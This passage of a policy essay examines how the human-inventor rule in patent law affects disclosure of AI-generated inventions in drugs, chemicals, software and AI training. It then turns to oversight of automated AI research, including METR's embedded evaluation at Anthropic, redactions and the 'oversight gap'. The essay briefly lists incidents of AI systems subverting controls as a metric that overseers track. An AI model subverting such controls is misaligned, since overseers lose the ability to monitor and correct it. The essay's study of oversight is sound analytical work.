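| What the compound is | Its structure, and a family of close relatives that the company also claims |
| How to make it | At least one route, with reagents, temperatures and yields |
| What it is for | The proposed use, with results from cells and mice |
| Who was responsible | The names of the company and its head of chemistry |
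| Which AI system designed it | Nothing |
| How much people steered the work | Nothing |
| How much computing it took | Nothing |
| How many other candidates there were | Perhaps some of the sixty compounds tested, but not the thousands of other designs |

None of these gaps violates the enablement requirement, because a chemist can make and use the compound without knowing who or what thought of it.

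The gaps in patent filings make it harder to judge AI progress. Suppose a rival's chemists found a similar drug by testing two million compounds over six years. The two patents could look much the same, and a reader couldn't tell that one of the projects took a few weeks and hardly any people. The number of failures is especially informative, because a system that finds a good drug in sixty attempts is far more capable than one that needs six million, but either could lead to the same patent. The public knows how many candidates the search for DN1 began with only because the researchers published a paper about it.

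Some experiments described in a patent may never have happened. US applicants can include "prophetic" examples, which describe results they expect but have not obtained. The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Based Tools in Practice* (2024) asks applicants who draft such examples with AI to help readers distinguish them from experiments that were carried out. A patent that lists 300 compounds is therefore weak evidence that an automated laboratory made them all.

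Patent filings may reveal more in bulk than individually. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) calls them the world's largest open-source intelligence database. If a company with six chemists filed applications covering forty unrelated diseases in a year, an analyst could reasonably suspect that it had automated its research. But AI can also draft the applications, and the USPTO doesn't generally require applicants to disclose that either, so a burst of filings might reflect automated drafting instead.

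National filing totals reveal little about AI-driven research. In testimony to Congress, the USPTO (2026) reported about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025, up 2% from the year before. AI-generated inventions could have multiplied from a small base without noticeably changing the total.

### Duties to disclose the use of AI

American applicants have no general duty to tell the patent office that AI helped make an invention. Under the 2024 guidance, they must do so only if the AI's role is "material to patentability", meaning roughly that it bears on whether the office should grant the patent. The office's example was evidence that a named inventor's contribution really came from an AI system. Prompts and outputs could also be material if there was doubt about whether any person had contributed enough to count as an inventor. An applicant who withholds material information in bad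 faith can lose the patent, and knowingly making a false statement to the office can be a crime.

That example relied on the significant-contribution test, which the USPTO withdrew in November 2025. The duty to disclose still applies because it comes from a federal regulation, and proof that nobody conceived the invention would presumably still be material. Even before the change, lawyers weren't sure how far the duty went. National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Inventions* called the USPTO's earlier inventorship guidance ambivalent and said it was too early to tell whether applicants had to disclose an AI system's contribution.

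In practice, the duty to disclose AI's role applies mainly when disclosure would defeat the application. The engineer who used AI to simulate her spiral groove doesn't have to mention it, and doing so wouldn't hurt her application. The gout company probably should disclose what its system did, but that would give the examiner a reason to refuse the patent.

Applicants in Europe and China do not seem to have a general duty to report AI use either. European applicants must name an inventor, but the European Patent Office doesn't check whether they have named the right one. China's patent office also expects a human inventor.

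Firms that file in several countries have another reason to say little. The law firm Brooks Kushman (2026) points out that the inventors named in one filing often carry over into related filings abroad, where the rules may differ. Germany's Federal Supreme Court let Thaler add that he had prompted DABUS to generate his invention. If a company made a similar statement in Germany, a competitor might quote it in an American court.

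### Missing inventions and mislabelled ones

De Rassenfosse and colleagues predicted in 2023 that if patent law treated AI-generated inventions less favourably, applicants would present theirs as something else, especially if such inventions couldn't be patented at all. They cite a precedent from 2000, when the USPTO began giving business-method applications a second review. John Allison and Starling Hunter found that applicants worded their applications to avoid it. Those applicants had to disguise the invention itself, while the gout company only has to omit a fact that nobody asks for.

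The human-inventor rule can therefore distort the public record by keeping some inventions out and causing others to appear as human work. Mislabelling is probably more common. In the earlier rough calculation, firms kept 75 of every 1,000 AI-generated inventions secret in the low case and 225 in the high case. On the same assumptions, they would file for 850 in the low case and 550 in the high case. Since the USPTO rejects applications that name an AI system as an inventor, nearly all the successful ones would name only people. Even in the high case, there would be more than twice as many mislabelled inventions as secret ones.

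If a patent credits a human with an AI's invention, the error hardly matters to a chemist who wants to make the patented compound. But for someone measuring AI progress, it may be worse than having no patent at all, because the patent looks like evidence of human productivity.

Firms sometimes describe the AI's role outside their patent filings. A patent protects its owner against copying, so the owner can discuss the invention more freely in papers and at trade shows. De Rassenfosse and colleagues count this openness as part of patents' contribution to disclosure. The published accounts of DN1 and rentosertib contain much more about the AI systems than a patent would need to.

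The human-inventor rule discourages candour about AI's role, so patents probably understate what AI contributed. The rule affects press releases too, because a competitor challenging a patent could cite a release announcing that AI had designed the molecule unaided. But companies that sell AI-driven drug discovery also want investors to believe that the AI did the work, so some of their announcements surely overstate its contribution.

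### Attempts to count AI-generated inventions

There seems to be no reliable count of AI-generated inventions. The best-known official source is the Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset, which identifies US patents and published applications that include AI, according to the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources*. It would therefore cover a speech-recognition program written entirely by people but omit a gout drug designed entirely by a machine.

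Researchers could search patents for passages in which applicants describe using AI to make the invention, but this would find only those who chose to mention it. Training a language model to recognise the rest would be hard because there is no collection of confirmed AI-generated inventions to train it on. Acikalin and colleagues, by comparison, could train theirs on applications that examiners had rejected under Alice. Thaler's applications are too few for this purpose, and the examples that de Rassenfosse and colleagues give, such as an aeroplane cabin and a racing-car chassis, are anecdotal.

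A survey of inventors would have the same incentive problem as the applications, because anyone who admitted that a machine had the idea would create evidence against their own patent. It might be better to track whether the number of patents per named inventor rises faster in fields that use AI heavily. That could reveal a large change, though cheaper drafting would also raise the number.

Patent filings are often less accurate than companies' own records and AI logs, but outsiders would usually see those only if a dispute over the patent reached court.

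### How much AI changes in 18 months

Even if the gout company described its AI system fully and honestly, readers would not see the description until 18 months after filing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

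If that pace holds, the horizon grows over a delay of d months by a factor of:

Growth = 2^(d/3.6)

An 18-month delay covers five doublings, a factor of 32. If a system could handle one-hour tasks when the company filed, its successors could handle 32-hour tasks, about four working days, by the time the application became public. Recent history roughly matches this. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, when applications from spring 2025 were becoming public, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

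The actual delay is often longer because applicants need time to test an invention and write it up. Six months of preparation would bring the delay to 24 months and the factor to about 100. If a US applicant requested non-publication and the patent took two and a half years to issue, the factor would be over 300.

These figures depend on the doubling time, which seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the reanalysis couldn't test for one possible bias, that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. A 10% change in the doubling time either way would put the 18-month growth factor between about 23 and 47. The horizons themselves are less certain, because an error in the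 human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a 32-fold increase in task length does not mean that AI becomes 32 times as capable. Drug design may also improve at a different rate from software, since experiments on cells and animals take time however good the model is.

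Patents are a poor early warning of what AI can do at almost any plausible rate of progress, because applications are usually published a year and a half after filing. They could be useful for reconstructing progress afterwards, as economists use old patents to study the chemical industry, if they accurately described AI's role in each invention. The delay does little harm for that purpose, and the missing information about AI's role is the bigger obstacle.

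### What the government sees

Officials can read an application as soon as it arrives, long before the public can. US law requires the USPTO to check new applications for inventions whose publication might harm national security. Combining its own account, in the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), with IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), the process works like this:

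1. USPTO staff decide whether an application warrants referral for a security review.
2. An interested agency, usually part of the Department of Defense, considers whether publication would be detrimental to national security.
3. If the head of the agency concludes that it would, the USPTO must issue a secrecy order.
4. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed for up to a year at a time.

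The mildest type of secrecy order lets the owner file in certain countries and use the invention widely, as long as nobody illegally exports the technical data. Another type treats the application like any other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Owners can ask the USPTO for permission to disclose the invention or to lift the order, but it forwards these requests to the defence agency, which decides.

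American firms can't avoid this review by filing abroad. The owner of an invention made in the United States needs a licence from the USPTO before filing in another country, unless a US application has been on file for at least six months without a secrecy order. A US application counts as a request for the licence. The USPTO expects nearly 7,000 requests a year for quick licences from applicants who have not yet filed in the United States. If the solvent firm patented its process only in Switzerland, it would still have to show the invention to the US government first.

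Secrecy orders are rare, but new ones rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024, according to official figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Navy requested 168 of the 2024 orders. In fiscal year 2025, there were 102 new orders and 30 cancellations, leaving 6,543 in force, according to an updated web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024). About one new application in 4,700 received an order that year.

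The government learns little about private research from most of these secrecy orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that the majority concerned inventions developed with government support, so an agency probably knew about them already. Orders on private inventors without such support are known as "John Doe" orders, and there were none in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Most orders also seem to involve military technology, though the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the current criteria were not public. Those criteria may be broader than one would guess from the numbers. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe a declassified document from 1971 that listed solar generators and computer-aided design among the technologies considered for restriction.

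Officials who screen patent applications for secrecy read the same text that the public would read later, so if an application omits the AI system, they learn no more about AI than the public does. Screening is better suited to catching a dangerous product, such as a new explosive, than to tracking the research system that designed it. IPWatchdog quotes Robert Stoll, a former commissioner for patents, as saying that secrecy work involves "only a few dozen" of the roughly 10,000 employees in that part of the office.

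Government reviewers can't screen a patent application that nobody files. Suppose the gout company's system also found a cheap route to a powerful explosive. If the company applied for a patent, military reviewers could read the recipe within months and stop its publication, but they would not learn of it through the patent system if the company kept it as a trade secret. The public would not see the recipe in either case, so secrecy would deprive only the government of the information. Export controls would still apply, but a firm that never sent the information abroad or shared it with foreigners might have no reason to contact the officials who enforce them.

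On average this loss is probably small. If AI-generated inventions were as likely as others to receive a secrecy order, and firms kept 75 to 225 of every 1,000 secret, the government would miss one invention that warranted an order for roughly every 21,000 to 63,000 that AI systems produced. But the worst case could be far more serious than the average, because a single recipe for a weapon could matter more than thousands of solvents.

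Owners of sensitive inventions have another reason not to file. Gross notes that firms might avoid the patent office so that they aren't ordered to keep their inventions secret. In 1945, officials discussing whether to continue the wartime system in peacetime worried that it would lead inventors to hide their work. The human-inventor rule gives the owner of an AI-generated explosive even less reason to file, because they would risk a secrecy order for a patent that might not be valid.

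## In which fields secrecy would grow

Patents disclose little about the AI behind an invention, and firms leave many of their inventions unpatented. If these include the inventions that best show what AI can do, the human-inventor rule deprives the public of very little knowledge of AI. The rule's effect on secrecy differs by field. Secrecy protects a catalyst better than a drug, because a rival can identify a drug from a tablet but can't identify a catalyst from the solvent it was used to make. The leading AI companies already keep many of their training methods secret, even when people invented them.

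### Drugs

No company can sell a drug and keep the molecule secret. Rivals could analyse the tablet, and US rules require the label to give the drug's structure anyway. The structure usually becomes public years earlier, because a company that wants a generic name such as "rentosertib" has to submit the structure to a naming body, which publishes it, often while the drug is still in trials.

If the gout company filed no patent application, it could keep its compound private until it needed a generic name, so chemists would see the structure perhaps a few years late. Failed compounds could stay secret permanently. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, and companies drop many more candidates before any trial. A patent application may be the only public record of a compound that a company abandons early, so secrecy in this field would mostly hide failed compounds.

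Regulators require a great deal of information about a new drug, but little about the AI that found it. An application for approval has to explain how the company makes the drug and how it affected the animals and people who took it, but not how anyone thought of the molecule. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that help to show a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality excludes drug discovery.

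Some AI drug developers publish more than they have to, as the teams behind DN1 and rentosertib did, and patents probably encourage this. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, points out that drug companies can patent the findings they publish, while AI companies often gain little from disclosing technical advances. His comments appear in a Chinese-language news article by 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. If drug developers doubted their patents, they might keep early research in private databases longer.

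They also patent some of their tools. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* counts patent families, or groups of filings on the same invention. Families on generative AI that works with molecules, genes or proteins fell from 523 in 2023 to 397 in 2024, then rose to 766 in 2025, only about 2% of all generative-AI families published that year. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) calls the small place of life sciences one of the most telling features of the analysis.

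These figures mainly cover software that handles molecules. There seems to be no reliable count of molecules designed by software. A developer can patent a molecule and keep the design system secret. The low figures could reflect that strategy or just a small industry.

A company with no valid patent could still launch its drug openly. The United States gives a new small-molecule drug five years in which makers of generics can't rely on the original company's test data, and gives biological drugs twelve. In the earlier model, five years without competition are worth 0.39 of the permanent profit, compared with 0.26 for a doubtful patent. The 0.39 figure slightly overstates the protection, because a rival that ran its own trials could enter sooner. Even so, some drugs without valid patents would still reach the market, where everyone could see the molecule. In this field, the human-inventor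 rule is more likely to lead companies to name a chemist as the inventor of a machine's idea, or to end a project, than to keep a lasting secret.

### Materials and manufacturing processes

A buyer who analyses the solvent firm's product finds the same solvent that every other supplier sells. The buyer might learn something about the process from trace impurities, but is unlikely to identify the catalyst. New materials are easier to study. A laboratory can measure an alloy's composition, but may struggle to reconstruct how the maker heated and cooled it.

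Regulation makes little of this public. A US company generally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it manufactures a new chemical commercially, but it can ask the agency to keep the chemical's identity confidential. If the solvent firm had found a new use for a catalyst already on the market, it wouldn't have to file that notice.

An enzyme designed by ORI, a system from the Chinese technology company Tencent, shows what such an invention might look like. ORI designs proteins and improves them through repeated rounds of testing. In 2026 a team led by Bing He reported in *Nature Communications* that ORI had produced a chitinase, an enzyme that breaks down the tough material in crab shells. It stays active at about 85 °C, while natural versions stop working at much lower temperatures. A company that processes shellfish waste could use an enzyme like this in its tanks for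 years without outsiders noticing.

Tencent had a strong incentive to publish. It makes its money from software, games and online services, so an impressive result is worth more to it as an advertisement than as a secret. A chemical company that uses AI to lower its own costs has more reason to keep its methods secret. The public will therefore hear about AI-generated processes mostly from firms that build AI systems, and may misjudge how many other such processes exist.

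The rule can push an invention into secrecy only if the firm would otherwise have patented it and is able to hide it. Many chemical processes meet both conditions, since chemical firms patent heavily and their processes are easy to hide. The earlier estimate was that the rule might push 75 to 225 of every 1,000 AI-generated inventions into secrecy. It assumed that owners without a patent would keep half of their inventions secret. For processes, 90% seems more realistic, which would raise the range to 135 to 405. For drugs, 10% would lower it to 15 to 45.

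These are guesses, because nobody has surveyed what firms with automated laboratories patent and what they keep secret. But the gap between the two fields is large enough that it would remain even if the guesses were considerably off.

### Software

Customers can see what a program does but not the code on the company's servers, and owners often succeed in keeping that code from anyone else. In early 2019, before Thaler filed his American applications, Katyal complained in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that proprietary algorithms resist scrutiny and that courts had refused to let criminal defendants see the source code behind evidence against them.

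Patents were already hard to get for much of this work after the Alice decision, and *Recentive v. Fox* made them harder to get for machine learning. Recentive Analytics owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to draw up "network maps", which set out what a broadcaster shows in each city. It sued Fox Sports for using similar techniques. WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications* explains how the appeals court ruled against Recentive in April 2025:

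1. Recentive conceded that it wasn't claiming machine learning itself and that any suitable technique would do.
2. The court therefore treated the patents as covering an abstract idea, the use of a generic technique in a particular setting.
3. Applying the technique to events and broadcasting for the first time did not add enough to make the idea patentable.

The ruling leaves room for patents on improvements to machine learning itself, and the USPTO has since encouraged them. In September 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a panel that included the office's director considered an application from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The application described a way to train one model on a series of tasks without losing what the model had already learned. The panel withdrew an objection that this was an abstract idea, because the method improved how the model worked. The USPTO later made the decision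 precedent for its own appeal board, though courts don't have to follow it.

Suppose an AI system works out that an ordinary forecasting model can schedule ferry crews. A patent on that idea would probably fail under *Recentive* even if a person had thought of it, so the human-inventor rule changes nothing. If the system instead invents a way to train the model on a tenth of the data, that method would have a reasonable chance of a patent had a person invented it, so the rule could matter.

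WilmerHale expects *Recentive* to make businesses consider trade secrets more seriously, and thinks secrecy could cover a model's configuration, training data and outputs. This is a law firm's prediction, but it fits what some software companies did after *Alice*. A shift towards secrecy in this field could easily be mistaken for a result of the human-inventor rule when the limit on patenting abstract ideas caused it.

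### Patents at AI companies

The rule changes even less at some of the companies that build the most capable models, because they apply for few patents. In 2025 OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications and Anthropic 7, while DeepSeek and xAI filed none related to AI, according to data from the patent data company IFI Claims in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). Google filed 671 and Microsoft 585. These counts date from July 2026, and applications usually stay confidential for 18 months, so they can't include everything filed in 2025. They probably reflect applications published that year.

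Company size explains part of the gap. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees and six applications for every thousand of them. Google's parent company has more than 180,000 employees and 671 AI applications, or fewer than four per thousand. Most of those employees don't work on AI, but the comparison shows that raw totals make OpenAI look more unusual than it is.

The patents' subject matter is better evidence. WIPO found that OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, mostly on product features such as image generation and text editing rather than the basic design of its models. Anthropic may have filed for fewer patents itself than its portfolio suggests. PatentVest, which sells patent analysis, attributes about 17 patent families to Anthropic but says that Anthropic originally filed only about one of them. PatentVest's count omits recent applications that the patent office has not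 published.

OpenAI's attitude to patents has changed somewhat. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) said that the company's reputation for avoiding patents was years out of date, since eleven of its patents and applications had appeared that year and it was paying for faster examination. These filings show that OpenAI does seek patents, but not that it patents its most important training methods. WIPO's later description suggests that it mostly doesn't patent those.

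### Publishing and withholding research

Researchers used to learn about new AI methods mainly from papers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in June 2017. A patent application filed that month would normally have appeared at the end of 2018, after other laboratories had built their own transformers. The public loses much more when a company stops publishing papers than when it stops filing patents.

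Some companies have cut back on publishing papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes a Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research. The report was based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

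Many AI start-ups publish hardly anything in scientific journals. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues searched for papers by all 317 AI companies that had reached a private valuation above $1 billion by 2025. As 许 reports, they counted only papers whose first or corresponding author worked at the company, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations in the sample, but only eight of its employees had published five or more such papers.

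The search left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, thinks the format matters less than whether outsiders get enough code, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to check the results.

The best available measure of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

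The drop in the average overstates the change, because the 2025 edition used new questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But companies in both editions also scored lower. OpenAI fell by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by between 2 and 6. The new questions may explain the small declines better than the large ones.

AI companies that patent more don't seem to be more transparent. IBM has 821 generative-AI patent families and scored 95 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the highest score in the index's history. Google has 1,083 families but is in a middle group, with OpenAI and Anthropic, that averaged 36. The kind of customer a company sells to may matter more. Companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on questions about data, computing and other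 inputs, but there were only four such companies, and one was IBM.

### Whether the human-inventor rule caused this secrecy

*Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) found that leading AI developers were both collecting patents and sharing much of their research, with exceptions such as companies doing national security work. Much of the retreat from openness therefore came in the same years as the DABUS rulings, so timing alone can't show what caused it.

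But a rule against machine inventors can't explain why companies withheld these methods, because people invented them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to describe the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. It could have named its own researchers as inventors on any patentable part of that work. DeepMind's restrictions likewise applied to papers by human scientists, and Fortune (2026) gives competition as the reason.

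AI companies would have the same reasons to keep their training methods secret if AI-generated inventions could be patented. A company can rarely tell whether a rival is using its method, and a patent would disclose that method to everyone. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta quoted by 许, says nobody paid Google for it. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that concern for trade secrets was also one reason Anthropic and OpenAI sought that control.

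Secrecy hasn't kept rivals from learning from these models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the allegation is right, competitors gained a good deal that the public did not. Developers normally have more reason to seek a patent when a secret won't last, but a patent on how Anthropic trained Claude wouldn't stop anyone from collecting Claude's answers.

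AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so more training methods will lack a human inventor. Denying patents on these methods changes little for a company that wouldn't have patented them. It could matter more at Google and Microsoft, which do file. Calvin and Leung explain that large technology companies often hold patents so that they can countersue. Suzanne Michel, a patent lawyer at Google, called this "mutually assured destruction" in 2013. A doubtful patent still works fairly well as a threat, because defeating it costs the other side money. These companies would therefore probably keep filing in their engineers' names.

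### Pressures towards openness

Lawsuits may lead even reluctant companies to build up patents. Quinn (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, reports that Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five AI patents. OpenAI could use its own patents to countersue only if the plaintiff had products, so the value of more patents would depend on who sues it next.

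The need to recruit researchers pushes companies to publish. Calvin and Leung describe how Apple's secrecy made it harder for the company to hire leading machine-learning researchers until it started a research journal in 2017. Zeki, a firm that tracks the movement of researchers, told Fortune that DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing may have weakened its appeal. But of those who left DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Neither company publishes full details of how it trains its models, so the chance to publish can't have been the main attraction for most of those who moved there.

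Developers that release their models' weights offer stronger counter-evidence. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a detailed account of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that taught it to reason, even though it had little interest in patents, at least in the United States. But a reader can't learn from the weights alone what data or how much computing went into a model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 on the transparency index, below the average for all companies, while two other open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81.

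The European Union may require AI developers to disclose some proprietary details, so Steptoe advises them not to rely on trade secrets alone. The requirement would apply whether a person or a machine invented the method.

### The fields compared

In the table, "data" marks entries supported by a count, survey or published record, and "inference" marks entries that follow from the incentives described above. Every estimate of the rule's effect is an inference, because nobody has measured that effect in any of the four fields.

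| Field | Present practice | Expected effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Companies rely heavily on patents (data). They disclose the molecule by the time they sell it (data) and may keep the design system secret (inference). | Little lasting secrecy about marketed drugs. More doubtful patents, abandoned projects and hidden failures (inference). |
| Materials and manufacturing processes | Many chemical firms file patents, and stronger trade secret law reduces their process patents (data). What automated laboratories hold back is unknown. | The largest increase in secrecy, mostly about chemistry and engineering (inference). |
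| Software | Alice reduced patenting in the areas it affected, and *Recentive* excludes generic uses of machine learning (data). Companies keep much of their code private (inference). | A small increase, mainly for technical improvements that could otherwise be patented (inference). |
| AI training methods | OpenAI and Anthropic file few patents, Google and Microsoft file many, and most large developers disclose little about training (data). | Almost none at companies that rarely file. At the others, more patents that name people for a machine's ideas (inference). |

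## What oversight of automated AI research depends on

The last premise of the secrecy argument, that overseers need the information in patents and have no better source for it, does not hold for the leading AI companies. Outside evaluators already read internal figures that no patent would contain, and some regulators can demand such records. But most of this access depends on the companies' consent, and the companies largely decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

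### What an overseer needs to know

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking an AI system's output for errors. It calls the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automation could widen this gap, because AI systems can produce more code and experiments than people can review, and a company with fewer researchers has fewer people who would notice a mistake. Automation could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and a company can monitor those systems continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept.

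To find out which is happening, an overseer needs answers to at least five questions.

| Question | Where the answer is | What a patent could add |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | Records of staff time, computing budgets, lists of what AI agents may do unsupervised | Nothing, since applicants needn't mention AI |
| How fast is capability rising? | Test scores, including those of unreleased models | A vague sign, usually 18 months late |
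| Which models does the company run internally? | Internal release dates and usage logs | Nothing |
| What safeguards does it use? | Safety policies, monitoring systems, outsiders' attempts to defeat them | Perhaps a safeguard's design, but not whether anyone uses it |
| What has gone wrong? | Incident reports and logs | Nothing |

Some of the information needed for oversight is in ordinary accounts, including one of Chan and colleagues' metrics, the capital share of research spending. If a laboratory spends $4 billion on researchers and $6 billion on computing one year, then $3 billion and $12 billion the next, its capital share rises from 60% to 80%. Machines may be taking over the researchers' work, but chips may also have become more expensive, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together. They would worry, for example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions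 while people were finding more defects in the AI's work.

Outsiders can estimate a few of these figures, such as the number of researchers, from public sources. For more sensitive ones, Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with the capital share, the division of computing power between uses, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and incidents of AI systems subverting controls. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has also advised the US government to measure how far the leading developers have automated their research.

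### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best evidence of what inside access adds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access lasted about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR could talk to Anthropic's researchers and see internal figures on training, along with the test results of models that the company had not released. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

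Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main analysis, which used a composite of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October.

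Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models are consistent with a single jump in capability and no lasting change in pace. The internal models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend, so anyone who looked only at released models could have missed evidence of a lasting change. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which matters because a model can help build its successor long before customers hear of it.

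The access showed that Anthropic's public account was slightly more reassuring than its private one. In August, as Brinsa recounts, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research but hadn't yet doubled the pace. In the version it showed METR, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

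An earlier review found a larger gap between the conclusion and the published evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had access to non-public material, including five passages cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

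METR could publish its conclusions about the speed-up in AI R&D at Anthropic, but not most of its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but it told readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

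### Voluntary access

Anthropic chose to give a METR team employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and a place to work. Under these terms Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that it can't veto METR's conclusions. The older terms, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), let Anthropic block their review entirely, although it didn't remove anything.

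OpenAI has made a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those tests are narrower. They show what a finished or nearly finished model can do, and reveal much less about how much of the research behind it was done by AI.

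Other developers have also cooperated at times. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. So redactions don't always hinder outside assessment, though they did in the study of research speed, where the evidence was commercially valuable.

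Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture, a consulting firm, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests. An evaluator who depends on a company for money or future access has a reason to go easy on it, and a company is most likely to regret its openness when the findings are bad.

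Companies also publish figures about themselves. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Less than two months later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Something may have changed in between, or the two statements may have been about different things. An outsider can't tell from the published figures, but an evaluator with access to the underlying data probably could.

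### Legal powers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes some disclosure compulsory. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally;
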